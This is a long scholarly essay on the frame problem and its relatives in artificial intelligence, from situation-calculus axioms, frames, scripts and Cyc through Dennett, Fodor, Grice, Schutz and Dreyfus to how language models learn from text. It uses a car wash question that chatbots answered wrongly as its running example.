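Two problems are closely related to the frame problem. The first, the qualification problem, is that nobody can list everything an action needs to succeed. McCarthy and Hayes ran into it in their telephone example, although the name came later. Somebody may have torn out the page with the number or inked it over. The caller may be blind, the phone company may have printed the wrong number, or the other party may have suddenly fallen ill. They remarked that they could think of as many more difficulties as they liked, so the designer can't exclude each one separately.

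This is close to Garfinkel's point that every agreement contains an unwritten "et cetera." It affects Reiter's method directly because, besides the successor state axioms, the method needs a precondition axiom for each action, giving the exact conditions for performing it. Driving requires a key, fuel, a working battery, an unblocked driveway, and so on. McCarthy and Hayes suggested letting the program conclude that a phone call "normally" goes through unless it has a statement to the contrary, though they warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless. Non-monotonic logics later did something much like this. They let a program ignore obstacles it has no information about, but somebody still has to specify that an empty tank is an obstacle.

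The ramification problem concerns indirect effects. If a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard and there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too. This follows from a law McCarthy and Hayes already had, that if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. But such a law conflicts with careless frame axioms. Suppose a designer has written that driving a car does not change the position of a child seat. When someone drives the car from home to the car wash with the seat inside, the program can prove both that the seat is at the car wash and that it is still at home.

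Successor state axioms avoid the contradiction only if the designer traces every indirect effect in advance and includes it in the axiom for the property it changes. This is a lot of work when the chain of effects is long. The frame default handles such chains more easily, because any effect the program can derive, however indirectly, blocks the assumption that nothing changed.

Lifschitz describes the RCS Advisor, a 2001 program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still maneuver in space when several parts of its control system had failed. Its designers specified that flipping a switch directly changes its position, and the program derived the further effects from a description of the system. A version of the frame default kept the signal on each wire the same unless something changed it.

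The foreword to Thielscher's *Challenges for Action Theories* (2000) calls these problems "cousins" of the frame problem and credits the book with a convincing solution to both, though a foreword is unlikely to be neutral. The proposed solution is a way to reason correctly about preconditions and indirect effects once a designer has supplied the relevant facts.

### The car wash request in axioms

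A small program for the car wash request shows how much the designer supplies. It needs three actions, Walk and Drive (both to the car wash) and Wash, and three properties, all false at the start. Leaving out return trips and fresh dirt, the successor state axioms are:

- CarThere(do(a, s)) ↔ a = Drive ∨ CarThere(s)
- OwnerThere(do(a, s)) ↔ a = Walk ∨ a = Drive ∨ OwnerThere(s)
- Clean(do(a, s)) ↔ (a = Wash ∧ OwnerThere(s) ∧ CarThere(s)) ∨ Clean(s)

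The goal is Clean. If the owner walks, the axiom for CarThere implies that the car stays at home, since walking is not driving and the car was not already at the car wash. Washing then has no effect, and the car stays dirty. If the owner drives, the owner and the car are both at the car wash, and washing makes the car clean. The program therefore selects driving, and its proof does not use the 50-meter distance.

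The hidden constraint is the condition CarThere(s) in the axiom for Clean, which a person put there. Without it, the program can prove that both plans produce a clean car. If its designer has also included a rule to save fuel when two plans work equally well, the program recommends walking, the same answer the chatbots gave. Its reasoning would be valid with or without the condition, and no step in the proof would reveal that the condition was missing.

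The program does well when the asker only wants a gift card. A designer can add an axiom that buying the card requires only the owner to be at the car wash. Both plans then work, and the program recommends walking. It does not over-activate, because the condition about the car applies only to washing, not to every trip to the car wash. But a person also had to read the English request and decide whether the goal was a clean car or a gift card.

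### What the solution presupposes

According to the 2016 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites Murray Shanahan's book *Solving the Frame Problem* (1997) and Lifschitz's article, the technical problem is more or less solved. That seems fair for the problem McCarthy and Hayes posed, because several methods now draw the right conclusions without the frame axioms, including in the Yale shooting story.

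Reasoning with compact axioms can still be slow. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) separates the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from the inferential one. A program that computes all 200 properties after ten actions may have to carry each property through each action. That takes 2,000 steps, most of which only establish that a property has not changed. Thielscher's fluent calculus is meant to avoid this within classical logic. Many practical programs use what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating only the parts of the stored description that an action changes.

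All of this assumes that someone has chosen suitable properties to describe. The philosopher Jerry Fodor illustrated this by inventing a property. He called a particle a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on. Turning the refrigerator off changes every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a designer could easily use logic to describe this change. The law of inertia works only with properties such as color and position, and the logic does not determine which properties those are.

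The designer must also know what can change each property, at least well enough for the purpose. The designers of the RCS Advisor knew this because engineers had built the control system and could describe its switches and wires. Everyday requests can draw on almost anything a person knows, and no one has a comparable description of that. The relevance problem begins here, and Daniel Dennett and Fodor reused the name "frame problem" for it.

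## Stored common sense and the problem of selecting from it, 1974 to 2008

In the 1970s, several artificial intelligence researchers set out to record, in a form programs could use, what people know about everyday situations. Earlier programs had relied on a few general techniques, such as theorem proving and search. Goldstein and Papert wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* that these techniques had proved hopelessly inefficient on complex problems that drew on a lot of knowledge.

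Goldstein and Papert illustrate the need for stored common sense with the sentence "John tickled the girl with the feather." Grammatically, either John or the girl may have the feather. But in "John tickled the girl with the funny nose," even a five-year-old takes the nose to be the girl's, because the child knows that people tickle with feathers and not with noses. They suggest attaching such knowledge to the words, so that an entry for "tickle" would list feathers as typical instruments and an entry for "girl" would allow for a nose.

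### Frames and scripts

The idea of storing knowledge this way came largely from their MIT colleague Marvin Minsky. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, complained that most theories broke knowledge into pieces too small to explain how quickly common sense works. He proposed that a person who meets a new situation retrieves a whole structure from memory, which he called a frame. It represents a stereotyped situation, such as being in a living room or going to a child's birthday party. (Despite the name, it has nothing to do with frame axioms.)

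A frame has slots for the details of a situation, and each slot usually has a default, a value that the program assumes until it learns otherwise. A frame for washing a car might have slots for the car, the driver and the place, with the default that the driver brings the car. A program using this frame would recommend driving, even though the asker hasn't said where the car is. If the asker mentioned that the car wash sends somebody to collect cars, the program could replace the default.

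Minsky also described what should happen when a frame does not fit. The program's current goals determine which of the frame's conditions have to match the situation. A failed match can suggest a replacement, as when something that doesn't fit the frame for a cube turns out to be a box lying on its side. If no frame fits well enough, the program adapts the closest one and stores the result.

This resembles Schutz's account of types, which people also apply until something goes wrong. Minsky credited Bartlett's work on memory, but acknowledged that his own paper often described structures without the processes that would use them. He also admitted that he wrote as if it were obvious how to attach the pieces to one another, when it was not. A program with thousands of frames still has to pick the right one from partial evidence, so it faces the relevance problem with larger units of knowledge.

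At Yale, Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson developed a similar idea for understanding stories. Bower et al. (1979) call it a specific elaboration of Minsky's theory. A script is a fixed chain of events that describes how a familiar situation normally goes, from the viewpoint of one participant. Schank, in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, sketches the customer's script for a restaurant:

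1. Entering: the customer goes in, finds a table and sits down.
2. Ordering: the customer gets a menu, reads it, decides and tells the waitress.
3. Eating: the customer receives the food and eats it.
4. Exiting: the customer asks for the check, tips the waitress, pays the cashier and leaves.

Each action makes the next one possible. Eating and paying are essential, but the other steps can vary. In a cafeteria, for example, people fetch their own food.

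In one of Schank's stories, John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. Schank can write "the waitress" and "the chef" without introducing them because the restaurant script already includes both. A program matches the sentences to steps in the script and assumes that the other steps happened too, so it can conclude that John sat down. The complaint isn't in the restaurant script, and Schank assigns it to a smaller script for complaining. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) describes a program called SAM that used scripts this way.

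The program also needs to know when a script applies. Words such as "restaurant" and "diner" trigger the restaurant script, and so does a mention of hunger. But the script does not apply when somebody delivers fuel oil to a restaurant. Schank writes that the designer must restrict the contexts in which the word triggers the script, which requires foreseeing those contexts. A program that retrieved a car-washing script at every mention of a car wash would make the error of over-activation by telling the person buying a gift card to drive.

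Some situations fit no script. In another of Schank's stories, a man who wants to become chief supervisor at a plant decides to get some arsenic. Readers suspect murder at once, though few can have a script for it. For such cases Schank proposed plans, which are general knowledge about goals and how to reach them. The man's goal is power, and much the same plan would work for someone who wanted to be king.

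Schank expected the plan for power to be complicated, so he began with a hungry bear that can talk to the other animals in its forest. To eat, the bear must find food, go to where it is and take it. If another animal has the food, the bear can ask for it, give a reason, bargain, threaten, steal or use force. Facts about the bear, such as whether it is honest or stronger than the other animal, narrow the choice. Schank thought a very small number of goals and methods would be enough to define the plans people use.

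This covers more situations than a script. One of the bear's rules is that anyone who wants to act on an object must be near it. That rule comes close to the hidden constraint in the car wash request, and nobody would have to write it specifically for cars. But the bear's rules do not explain the arsenic. A reader has to know that arsenic is poisonous, that somebody may already hold the job, and that this person's death would leave it vacant. The program would have to use a plan for gaining power to find these facts among everything it knows about chemicals and factories.

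Dennett argued in *Cognitive Wheels* that scripts and frames solve the problem in advance for the cases a designer expects. In other cases, a program that relies on them can behave like an insect that repeats its routine after the routine has stopped making sense. The designer can add a provision for each failure, but then the designer, not the program, learns from the mistake. Dennett granted that people use stereotypes too, but they make their own and have a deeper understanding to fall back on.

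### Hamburgers, eggplants and Cyc

Searle (1978), in *Literal meaning*, gives reasons to doubt that a designer could eventually write down enough provisions. He imagines ordering a hamburger, medium rare, with ketchup and mustard but not much relish. In one case, which Dreyfus had suggested to him, the waiter brings it inside a cubic yard of solid plastic that only a jackhammer can open. In another, the hamburger is a mile wide, and the restaurant smashes down a wall to slide one edge in. Searle thinks neither delivery fulfills the order, even though he said exactly what he meant.

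The customer could add that he wants no plastic and no mile-wide hamburgers, but Searle gives two reasons why this would not complete the order. The assumptions are indefinite in number, so the customer would never know when to stop. Each added sentence also depends on further assumptions, as Garfinkel's students found when he kept asking them to clarify a conversation. In another of Searle's examples, a man asked to shut the door chops it out of the wall along with its frame, stands both in the middle of the room and latches the door. If the speaker tried to prevent this by mentioning walls and door frames, somebody could misapply those words in the same way.

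The assumptions behind a sentence can also change from one occasion to another. Someone who says "The cat is on the mat" normally takes gravity for granted. But suppose astronauts see pairs of cats and mats float past their window, some upside down from where the astronauts sit. One of the astronauts could truthfully use the sentence to say which way up a pair was. A designer therefore couldn't attach the condition "in a gravitational field" to every use of the sentence.

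Searle's point about number is less damaging than it looks. A program doesn't need a stored rule against plastic if it has the information that the customer wants to eat the hamburger and can infer that the plastic prevents this. Schank's script already gives hunger as the reason for the visit. One purpose can rule out any number of bad deliveries, just as one rule of addition covers any number of sums. However, the program also needs information about plastic and teeth, and it has to apply that information when the plate arrives. Hunger also doesn't rule out the mile-wide hamburger, since the customer could still eat part of it.

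Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores describe a conversation about water in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). One person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and another says yes. The first person looks, can't see any and asks where it is. The other replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer was true but useless to somebody who wanted a drink, and a program with no information about plant cells would have given a better one.

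A designer could try to fix this by defining "water" as a liquid that somebody can pour into a glass, but the definition would fail for someone who asks the same question because they want to keep camera film in the refrigerator and are worried about damp. For that person, moisture on the shelf counts as water. Each asker could explain their purpose in one sentence, but the designer has to provide for all such purposes before anybody asks.

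Searle's examples count against listing the assumptions behind each sentence separately. He left open whether somebody could write a single list of everything people take for granted, independent of particular sentences, though he expected enormous practical difficulties.

The largest attempt at something like that list was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. His staff wrote common-sense facts and rules by hand in a logical language. Lenat hoped the program would eventually contain enough of them to learn most of the rest by reading. Over about four decades and well over a thousand person-years of work, the collection grew to tens of millions of statements. Organizations used it for particular tasks such as searching medical records, but Cyc never got to the point of learning mainly by reading.

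Two features of Cyc suggest that size made selection harder. The staff divided the statements into "microtheories," because many statements hold only in some contexts. For example, Dracula is a vampire in one microtheory, but vampires don't exist in another. This division keeps contradictions apart and narrows the search, but the program then has to select the right microtheory. Dreyfus argued that rules for recognizing a context lead to a regress of contexts, because applying them requires a wider context, which the program must also recognize, and so on without end. The staff also wrote more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning programs, because general theorem proving was too slow on such a large collection.

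### Dennett's three robots

Dennett used a story about three robots to separate the problem of having knowledge from the problem of selecting it. The first robot, R1, needs to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is also on the wagon. R1 has this fact in its memory but fails to conclude that the bomb will come out with the battery.

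The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which works out the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling the wagon will not change the color of the walls. The bomb goes off while the robot is starting to prove how many times the wheels will turn. The third robot, R2D1, can label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

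R2D1 fails because it has to examine a fact before it can label it irrelevant. Dennett quotes a similar point from Minsky, that adding axioms about relevance to classical logic removes none of the unwanted conclusions and only produces more statements saying they are irrelevant. Dennett also doubts that the procedures of non-monotonic logics resemble anything people do.

Better knowledge would not have saved the robots either. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of everything its action might bring about. The wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and the bomb will stay on the wagon with probability 0.997. R1D1 still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others. Dennett writes that a "walking encyclopedia" will walk over a cliff unless it can find the right facts in time.

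To show how much knowledge an ordinary task requires, he describes making himself a midnight snack. He has to know that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle, and that he can't spread mayonnaise with a hand that is holding the jar. He also knows that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives and that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest. He estimates that there are trillions of such facts. Nobody could store them one by one, and no small set of axioms would yield them all, because most do not follow from one another.

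Dennett would have acted differently if somebody had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the beer explosive. He treats this sensitivity to changed facts as a mark of intelligence, and Li and colleagues' measure of selectivity tests for something similar. Dennett concludes that people must somehow examine such information, perhaps unconsciously. This goes a little too far, because a man who would put down his sandwich on hearing that it was poisoned need not have considered poison beforehand. But the ability to react to a warning helps only when somebody gives one. R1 got no warning about the bomb, and the person who asks about the car wash does not mention where the car is.

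Dennett did not think the problem showed that machines could never be intelligent. He reasoned that people make snacks, so there must be some way to do it. He also credited artificial intelligence researchers with discovering a question that philosophers had overlooked.

### Fodor's argument and fast lookup

Fodor was more pessimistic. He held that when people decide what to believe, anything they know might matter, just as evidence for a scientific theory may come from any field. For example, a strike at a distant chemical plant could affect someone's plan to wash a car if it left the car wash without soap. He contrasted this with perception, which uses only a limited store of information. Someone who knows that two lines are equally long may still see one as longer, because the visual system does not use that knowledge.

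If nothing can be excluded in advance, a program seems to need to consult everything it knows, with no clear point at which to stop. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking." He considered it a fundamental barrier to explaining such thinking as computation, and still defended this view in 2008.

An index lets a program look up a fact without examining everything it knows, but something still has to choose the words to look up, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of bananas and mandolins.

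In the car wash request, "50 meters" and "walk" retrieve facts about short trips, and "car" retrieves facts about license plates and tires as well as the car's location. A designer could arrange the index so that the car's location came first whenever somebody asked how to get to a car wash. The program would then answer correctly, but the designer would have decided what was relevant. Fast lookup helps a program find a given fact sooner, but it doesn't explain how the program could determine which fact is relevant.

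### Replies that limit the search

McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy of updating only what an action changes also reduces the computation needed. But a robot that moves a cup may overlook the spoon in it and leave the spoon's old position in its records. Dennett describes the same problem with an early proposal to assume that an action changes only what its definition mentions. On that assumption, if he carries his plate to the table, the turkey on it stays in the kitchen. R1 made the same mistake with the bomb. A designer can add a rule that things on a plate or wagon move with it, but the strategy gives the program no way to discover that it needs such a rule, so somebody has to decide beforehand what is relevant.

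McDermott also pointed out that people overlook consequences they had all the information to foresee, as novice chess players often do. The general idea is bounded rationality, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon and holds that a person with limited time and memory does well to settle for a good enough answer. This weakens one form of Fodor's challenge. We don't need to explain how a robot could be certain that it had missed nothing, because people are never certain of that either. Dennett adds that people make up for sloppy planning by checking often as they go along.

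Fodor replied that a limited search still has to consider the right facts. A program that considered ten facts at random would finish quickly and be useless. "If it's close, walk" is a bounded rule that uses a single fact, takes almost no time and usually works. It fails at the car wash because distance is the wrong fact to use there. Bounded rationality can explain why somebody would give the wrong answer in that case, but not why most people give the right one.

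### Help from the speaker

A request differs from the robots' task because the other person is cooperating. Under Grice's cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. In his best-known example, a driver says he is out of petrol, and a passerby replies that there is a garage around the corner. The driver can infer that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, since otherwise the remark would be pointless.

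The same principle deals with an obstinate listener whom Dennett borrows from McCarthy. Asked how to get three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a small boat, this listener proposes a bridge half a mile upstream, because nobody said there wasn't one. A cooperative listener assumes that the puzzle includes what is needed to solve it. Likewise, someone who hears the car wash question can assume that the asker mentioned washing the car for a reason.

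But one of Grice's maxims is to be relevant, and he admitted that this instruction concealed difficult questions about what relevance is and how it shifts during a conversation. His principle gives a listener good reason to look for an unstated connection, but it works only if the listener can recognize one.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson tried to explain that ability in *Relevance* (1986). In their theory, a remark is more relevant the more it changes what the listener believes and the less effort it takes to process. A change may be a new conclusion, stronger support for an old belief or a reason to give one up. The listener considers interpretations in order of how easily they come to mind and stops at the first one that is as relevant as the speaker led them to expect.

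This gives the listener a point at which to stop thinking, which Hamlet lacked. Sperber and Wilson also had an answer to Fodor's comparison with science. A speaker chooses words so that a particular listener can find the point without much trouble, whereas the evidence scientists find in nature is not arranged to help them. The number of facts that could matter in principle is therefore less of a problem for the listener, because the speaker has done part of the selecting.

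Sperber and Wilson's theory can explain both answers to the car wash question. "Walk" comes to mind easily because the distance is short, and a listener satisfied with it stops there. A more careful listener notices that this answer ignores the remark about washing the car, and keeps thinking until they realize the car has to be at the car wash. The theory does not explain why some facts come to mind more easily than others. The driver who is out of petrol understands the remark about the garage mainly because the fact that garages sell petrol comes to mind at once. Sperber and Wilson explain when a listener stops and partly explain how a listener judges relevance, but they assume that the right facts come to mind early.

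### Many processes at once

Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a way to select relevant knowledge from memory in "Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem" (2005). They objected to the idea that a single central process must look through everything a person knows. In Baars's theory of the mind, many specialized processes run at the same time, mostly unconsciously. They compete for access to a shared workspace, and the winner's information goes out to all the others. Each process responds if it has something to contribute, and its response may win the next round.

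In R1's case, the plan to pull the wagon would enter the workspace, and a process that deals with things resting on other things would respond that the bomb will move too. Processes for wall colors would do nothing, and no central process would have to examine them and put them on a list. In the case of the car wash request, the suggestion to walk would go out to every process, including one for washing things, which could respond that the car is still at home.

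This avoids R2D1's problem and makes it plausible that a mind could draw on anything it knows without checking it all one by one. It also requires less foresight from a designer than a script does, because the processes can combine in ways nobody planned. But each process still has to detect that the current message concerns it, and the competition has to favor the response about the bomb over one about squeaking wheels. A designer who sets these responses by hand has again done the selecting. If experience sets them, someone has to explain how, and Dennett had complained in the 1980s that nobody had a workable idea of how past experience might guide a person in making new frames or scripts.

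## Schutz and Dreyfus compared

Schutz and Dreyfus, the critic of artificial intelligence who held that much of the background is know-how, both thought things are relevant to people because of what they want and care about. But they would give different descriptions of someone who answers the car wash question correctly, and the difference affects what to expect from a machine that has learned from text. Neither man wrote about the question, so both descriptions are extrapolations from what they said about other cases.

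For Schutz, the asker's purpose determines what is relevant. The asker's wish for a clean car makes the car part of the theme and brings to mind what the listener knows about car washes.

Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, describes common sense as know-how that lets people experience what is relevant as they deal with things and people. On this account, a person who is used to cars does not have to select what is relevant. Standing in the driveway with a dirty car and the keys, they get in without having considered walking and rejected it. Similarly, Dreyfus says that when a listener understands a word in one sense, its other meanings "simply do not arise," although a programmer may think that the listener narrows the meanings down to one.

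Dreyfus supported this view with his brother Stuart's account of how people acquire skills. A beginner at chess follows rules about features that anyone can pick out without understanding the game, such as how many pieces each side has. A competent player sets a goal and looks for whatever is relevant to it. With more experience, players notice the important aspects of a position without searching for them, and a grandmaster usually sees the right move almost immediately. Dreyfus saw no reason to think that the grandmaster still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously, just as there is no reason to think that a cyclist who learned with training wheels still rides on invisible ones.

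Schutz's listener resembles Dreyfus's competent player, who uses a goal to find what matters. Dreyfus could accept that description of an inexperienced driver who has to think the trip through, but not of someone who has driven for twenty years.

Schutz and Dreyfus disagree less than they seem to, because Schutz did not think of selection as a deliberate act. *Relevance as the Moving Ground of Semiosis* (2022) points out that, for him, people are always "living in" their relevances, even when they are not "looking to" them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he liked an example from the philosopher Henri Bergson, in which a person looks back on a decision and sees a choice between two clear possibilities, when in fact the person had wavered among several options that changed along the way. If a driver said afterward, "I thought about walking, but the car had to be there,"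 Schutz and Dreyfus would both distrust the explanation, because the driver may never have made that comparison.

Dreyfus's account fits the asker in the driveway better than the listener, who has only two sentences to go on. He counted dealing with people as a skill too, so he could say that an experienced listener hears the question as one about taking the car in. But that would not easily explain why nearly three in ten people in the Rapidata survey chose walking, since many of them presumably drive. He could reply that people clicking through a survey are not really in the situation. That reply is no easier to check than Schutz's reply that their purpose was to finish the survey.

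### Types and skills

Schutz and Dreyfus agree that nothing is relevant in itself. Schutz denies that there are facts "pure and simple," and Dreyfus argues that whether a person standing still in an elevator on an ocean liner is moving depends on why somebody wants to know. They also agree that people rarely notice the background. Dreyfus writes that human practices pervade our lives "as water encompasses the life of a fish."

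Schutz and Dreyfus disagree about what the background consists of. Schutz describes a stock of knowledge organized by types, so that a person who sees a chair grasps it as a chair and expects to be able to sit on it. Dreyfus objects that "something one can sit on" also fits saddles, thrones and toilets. Chairs are for sitting on only because human knees bend the way they do and because people use chairs with tables, desks and lamps. People also know how to sit in a dentist's chair or a beanbag, at an interview or in a bar. Dreyfus doubts that anyone could turn all this into facts and rules.

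The chair example shows that a short definition fails and that a complete description would be very long, but not that a description is impossible. Dreyfus conceded that for years he had no argument for his suspicion that facts and rules could not represent know-how. His brother's account of skill was meant to provide one, but critics replied that it described only how expertise feels, and that symbols and rules must still produce the behavior. Dreyfus then pointed to neural networks, which learn from examples of situations and responses without being given rules. This answers the claim that only rules could produce intelligent behavior, but it leaves open what happens in an expert's brain.

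Schutz and Dreyfus drew these views from different philosophers. Schutz built on Husserl, who wanted to describe the mind without relying on any belief about the world outside it. *Husserl and the Representational Theory of Mind* (McIntyre, 1986) quotes a passage in which Husserl imagines all of nature destroyed, including his own body, while his consciousness continues. Dreyfus followed Husserl's successor Martin Heidegger, who held that shared practices come before any grasp of separate facts, and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who made the body central to perception.

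Schutz and Dreyfus differ on how people come to share a background. Schutz emphasizes what people learn from one another, much of it through language. Dreyfus also gives culture a large role, but by culture he mainly means what people do, which he thinks depends on their having similar bodies and needs.

### Dreyfus's charge against Husserl

Dreyfus thought that Husserl made the same mistake that artificial intelligence researchers later made. If Dreyfus was right, Schutz may have inherited it from Husserl.

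Husserl used "noema" for the mental representation through which a person is aware of an object. As Dreyfus reads him, a noema includes expectations about a type of object. Someone who sees the front of a house, for example, expects it to have a back and an inside. Some of these expectations hold for anything that counts as a house, and others are only likely to hold. Dreyfus found the same structure in Minsky's frames, which have a fixed top level and default values below it.

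Dreyfus predicted that frames would fail as Husserl's project had. Husserl spent about twenty years trying to specify what the noemata of everyday objects contain, and kept having to include more of a person's total knowledge of the world. At 75, he called himself "a perpetual beginner." Heidegger's explanation was that shared practices determine which features of an object matter, so nobody could make progress on the objects without first clarifying the practices. Programs face a similar difficulty in Dreyfus's regress of contexts, in which rules for recognizing a context always need a wider context.

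He repeated the comparison in his introduction to *Husserl, Intentionality, and Cognitive Science* (Dreyfus and Hall, 1982), where he wrote that Husserl was emerging as "the father of current research in cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence." Dreyfus was a critic of that research and did not mean the description as praise.

McIntyre, who contributed to the same volume, accepts part of the comparison. Husserl explains thought by something like inner representations, and he wants a description that would apply to any thinker, whether human, angel or devil. That resembles the idea that a brain and a computer could run the same program. But McIntyre doubts that Husserl thought the mind works on the form of its symbols, as a computer does. In 1925, Husserl warned against expecting psychology to be a "mathematics of the mind." Lotz (2007), in *Cognitivism and Practical Intentionality*,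 goes further, arguing that Dreyfus misunderstood Husserl, who had his own account of practical activity and the living body.

Dreyfus's notes also give some reason for doubt. In the first edition of his book, he wrote that noemata have a kind of indeterminacy that no formal symbol structure can express. He later decided that whatever can be abstracted can be formalized, and cited a passage where Husserl calls the noema a "system of predicates," but he admitted that Husserl was unclear on the point. Noemata and frames do seem alike as structures of expectation, but the case that Husserl had in mind something a computer could run is much weaker.

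### Whether the charge reaches Schutz

Schutz does not appear in the index or notes of Dreyfus's book, so extending the charge to him is an inference. Part of it seems to apply, because Schutz's types resemble Minsky's frames. If somebody listed a person's whole stock of knowledge as types, the list would look much like a library of frames, and a program using it would have the same trouble finding the right type.

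*Relevance as the Moving Ground of Semiosis* contrasts Schutz's types, which stay open to change, with fixed rules. This contrast is not enough to answer the criticism of Schutz, since Minsky's frames were adaptable too.

Schutz's starting point gives him a better defense. Heidegger complained that Husserl tried to describe objects before clarifying the shared practices that give them significance. Schutz's main subject was the social world, and he made a person's current purpose decide which type applies, so he did not treat practices as one more item to add to the description of a chair. But this still doesn't explain how a person with a given purpose arrives at the right type.

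Whether Schutz escapes the rest of the charge depends on whether his types include a readiness to handle things, which is an open question. Some evidence suggests that they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in his early manuscripts he tried to describe experience before people apply concepts to it, and complained that he could do so only by using concepts. Later, he distinguished planned action from unplanned, spontaneous activity, such as noticing something nearby. However, his theory of motives is about planned action and covers little of the skilled, unplanned activity that interested Dreyfus. John O'Neill later combined Schutz's thought with Merleau-Ponty's by concentrating on the living body, so the two approaches are at least compatible.

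### Expectations for a system trained on text

Schutz died in 1959 and Dreyfus in 2017, before chatbots like those that failed the car wash question existed. What follows is therefore inferred from their theories and is not a prediction either of them made.

If people get much of their stock of knowledge from others through language, text should contain a good deal of it. *Relevance as the Moving Ground of Semiosis* calls a person's mother tongue a chief medium for taking in the world and understanding other people. Someone who had read thousands of stories about car washes but never seen one would know that people arrive in their cars and leave with clean ones. If Schutz's theory is right, a system trained on text should also be able to learn such typical background.

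Text is a poorer guide to the particular asker. It shows what people usually want and where their cars usually are, but this asker may have left the car at the car wash that morning. The system has no errand of its own, so it has to infer the purpose from a stranger's typed request. Schutz thought the risk of misunderstanding was greatest in this kind of anonymous contact. The system's errors should mostly be answers that suit a typical asker but not this one.

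The original car wash question doesn't fit this expectation well. The asker states the purpose, and a car at home is typical, yet the chatbots recommended walking. Schutz's theory can describe this error but gives no reason to expect it.

Dreyfus's theory applies less directly to language models. His main argument was against programs built from facts and rules, so it does not carry over to language models, which are neural networks. In 1992 he welcomed neural networks as a far more plausible approach.

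But a network also has to respond to situations it was not trained on, and Dreyfus notes that its designer can only hope it will extend what it has learned appropriately. Whether it does depends on which situations it treats as similar. In chess, moving one pawn by one square can change a position completely, while two positions can be alike without having a single piece on the same square. A player recognizes the likeness by knowing what is at stake. In everyday life, what is at stake depends on human needs and purposes. Dreyfus thought that people can call bees and bats intelligent only because they suppose these animals share some human needs, such as food and company.

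A system without a body or needs would have to learn from text alone which situations are alike. It should do well in situations people often write about. In unfamiliar ones, it may generalize differently from people, especially where the answer depends on what a body can do or what a person needs. The car wash question fits this expectation better than it fits Schutz's. Cars and short walks are both familiar, but people seldom ask whether to walk to a car wash, and the question closely resembles others where "walk" is the right answer.

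Two points weaken the inference from Dreyfus. The text that language models learn from was written by people with bodies and needs, so a model might learn to generalize as they do without having a body or needs itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also corrected itself as soon as Jo asked how the car would get washed, which suggests that its mistake did not come from lacking something only a body could have taught it.

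| | Expectation from Schutz | Expectation from Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|
| Common background | Mostly learnable, because people pass types on in language | Learnable for situations that people often write about |
| Main weakness | This asker's circumstances and purpose | Unfamiliar situations where the body or human needs matter |
| Effect of stating the purpose and circumstances | Most errors disappear | The answer improves, but similar errors return in new situations |
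| Result that would count against it | Many errors remain after the asker has stated both | The system does as well as people in unfamiliar situations of this kind |

A wrong answer to a single request can fit both Schutz's account and Dreyfus's. If a model recommends walking to the car wash, it may have taken the asker for a typical pedestrian, or it may have treated the trip as similar to the wrong errands. To test which account fits better, a tester could state the purpose and circumstances in full and then vary the physical task. For example, someone at the top of a ladder with a full pot of soup might ask for the quickest way down. If the model understood the purpose but still gave advice that would spill the soup, and made similar mistakes across many such tasks, the results would support Dreyfus's expectation more than Schutz's. The tester would also have to show that the tasks were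 unfamiliar to the model, which is difficult because its training text is too large for anyone to read.

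## What language models learn from text, 2018 to 2026

Language models get their background from a training task that makes no mention of it. In pretraining, the model goes through a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, learned this way from several thousand unpublished books, and its successors learned from much of the public web. For a passage of T tokens, the training program tries to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

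L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for all the model's adjustable numbers, and p_θ is the probability the model assigns to the token the writer used, given the tokens before it. The loss is zero if the model assigns every such token a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall.

Suppose a story contains the sentence "The car was filthy and the car wash closed at noon, so she drove there after breakfast." A model that gave "drove" a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.51 on that word, compared with 2.30 for a model that gave it 0.1.

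The writer knew, without stating it, that a car has to be at the car wash to get clean, and this affected the choice of verb. It will also affect later details in the story, such as the line of cars at the entrance or the wet windshield on the way home. A model whose numbers reflect this fact will predict the verb and these details better, so training can reward a model for picking up a fact that is never stated in the text.

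However, the loss depends only on the probabilities, not on how the model arrived at them. Associating "car wash" with "drove" usually lowers the loss as much as using information about where the car has to be. The two lead to different predictions only in unusual cases, such as the trip to buy a gift card, and these have little effect on a loss averaged over an enormous amount of text.

### How attention weighs words

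Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises the vectors through a series of layers. Attention is the step in each layer that lets other tokens affect a token's vector.

The model computes three further vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with another token's key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The larger the dot product, the more of the second token's value goes into the first token's new vector. For all tokens at once, the formula is:

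Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

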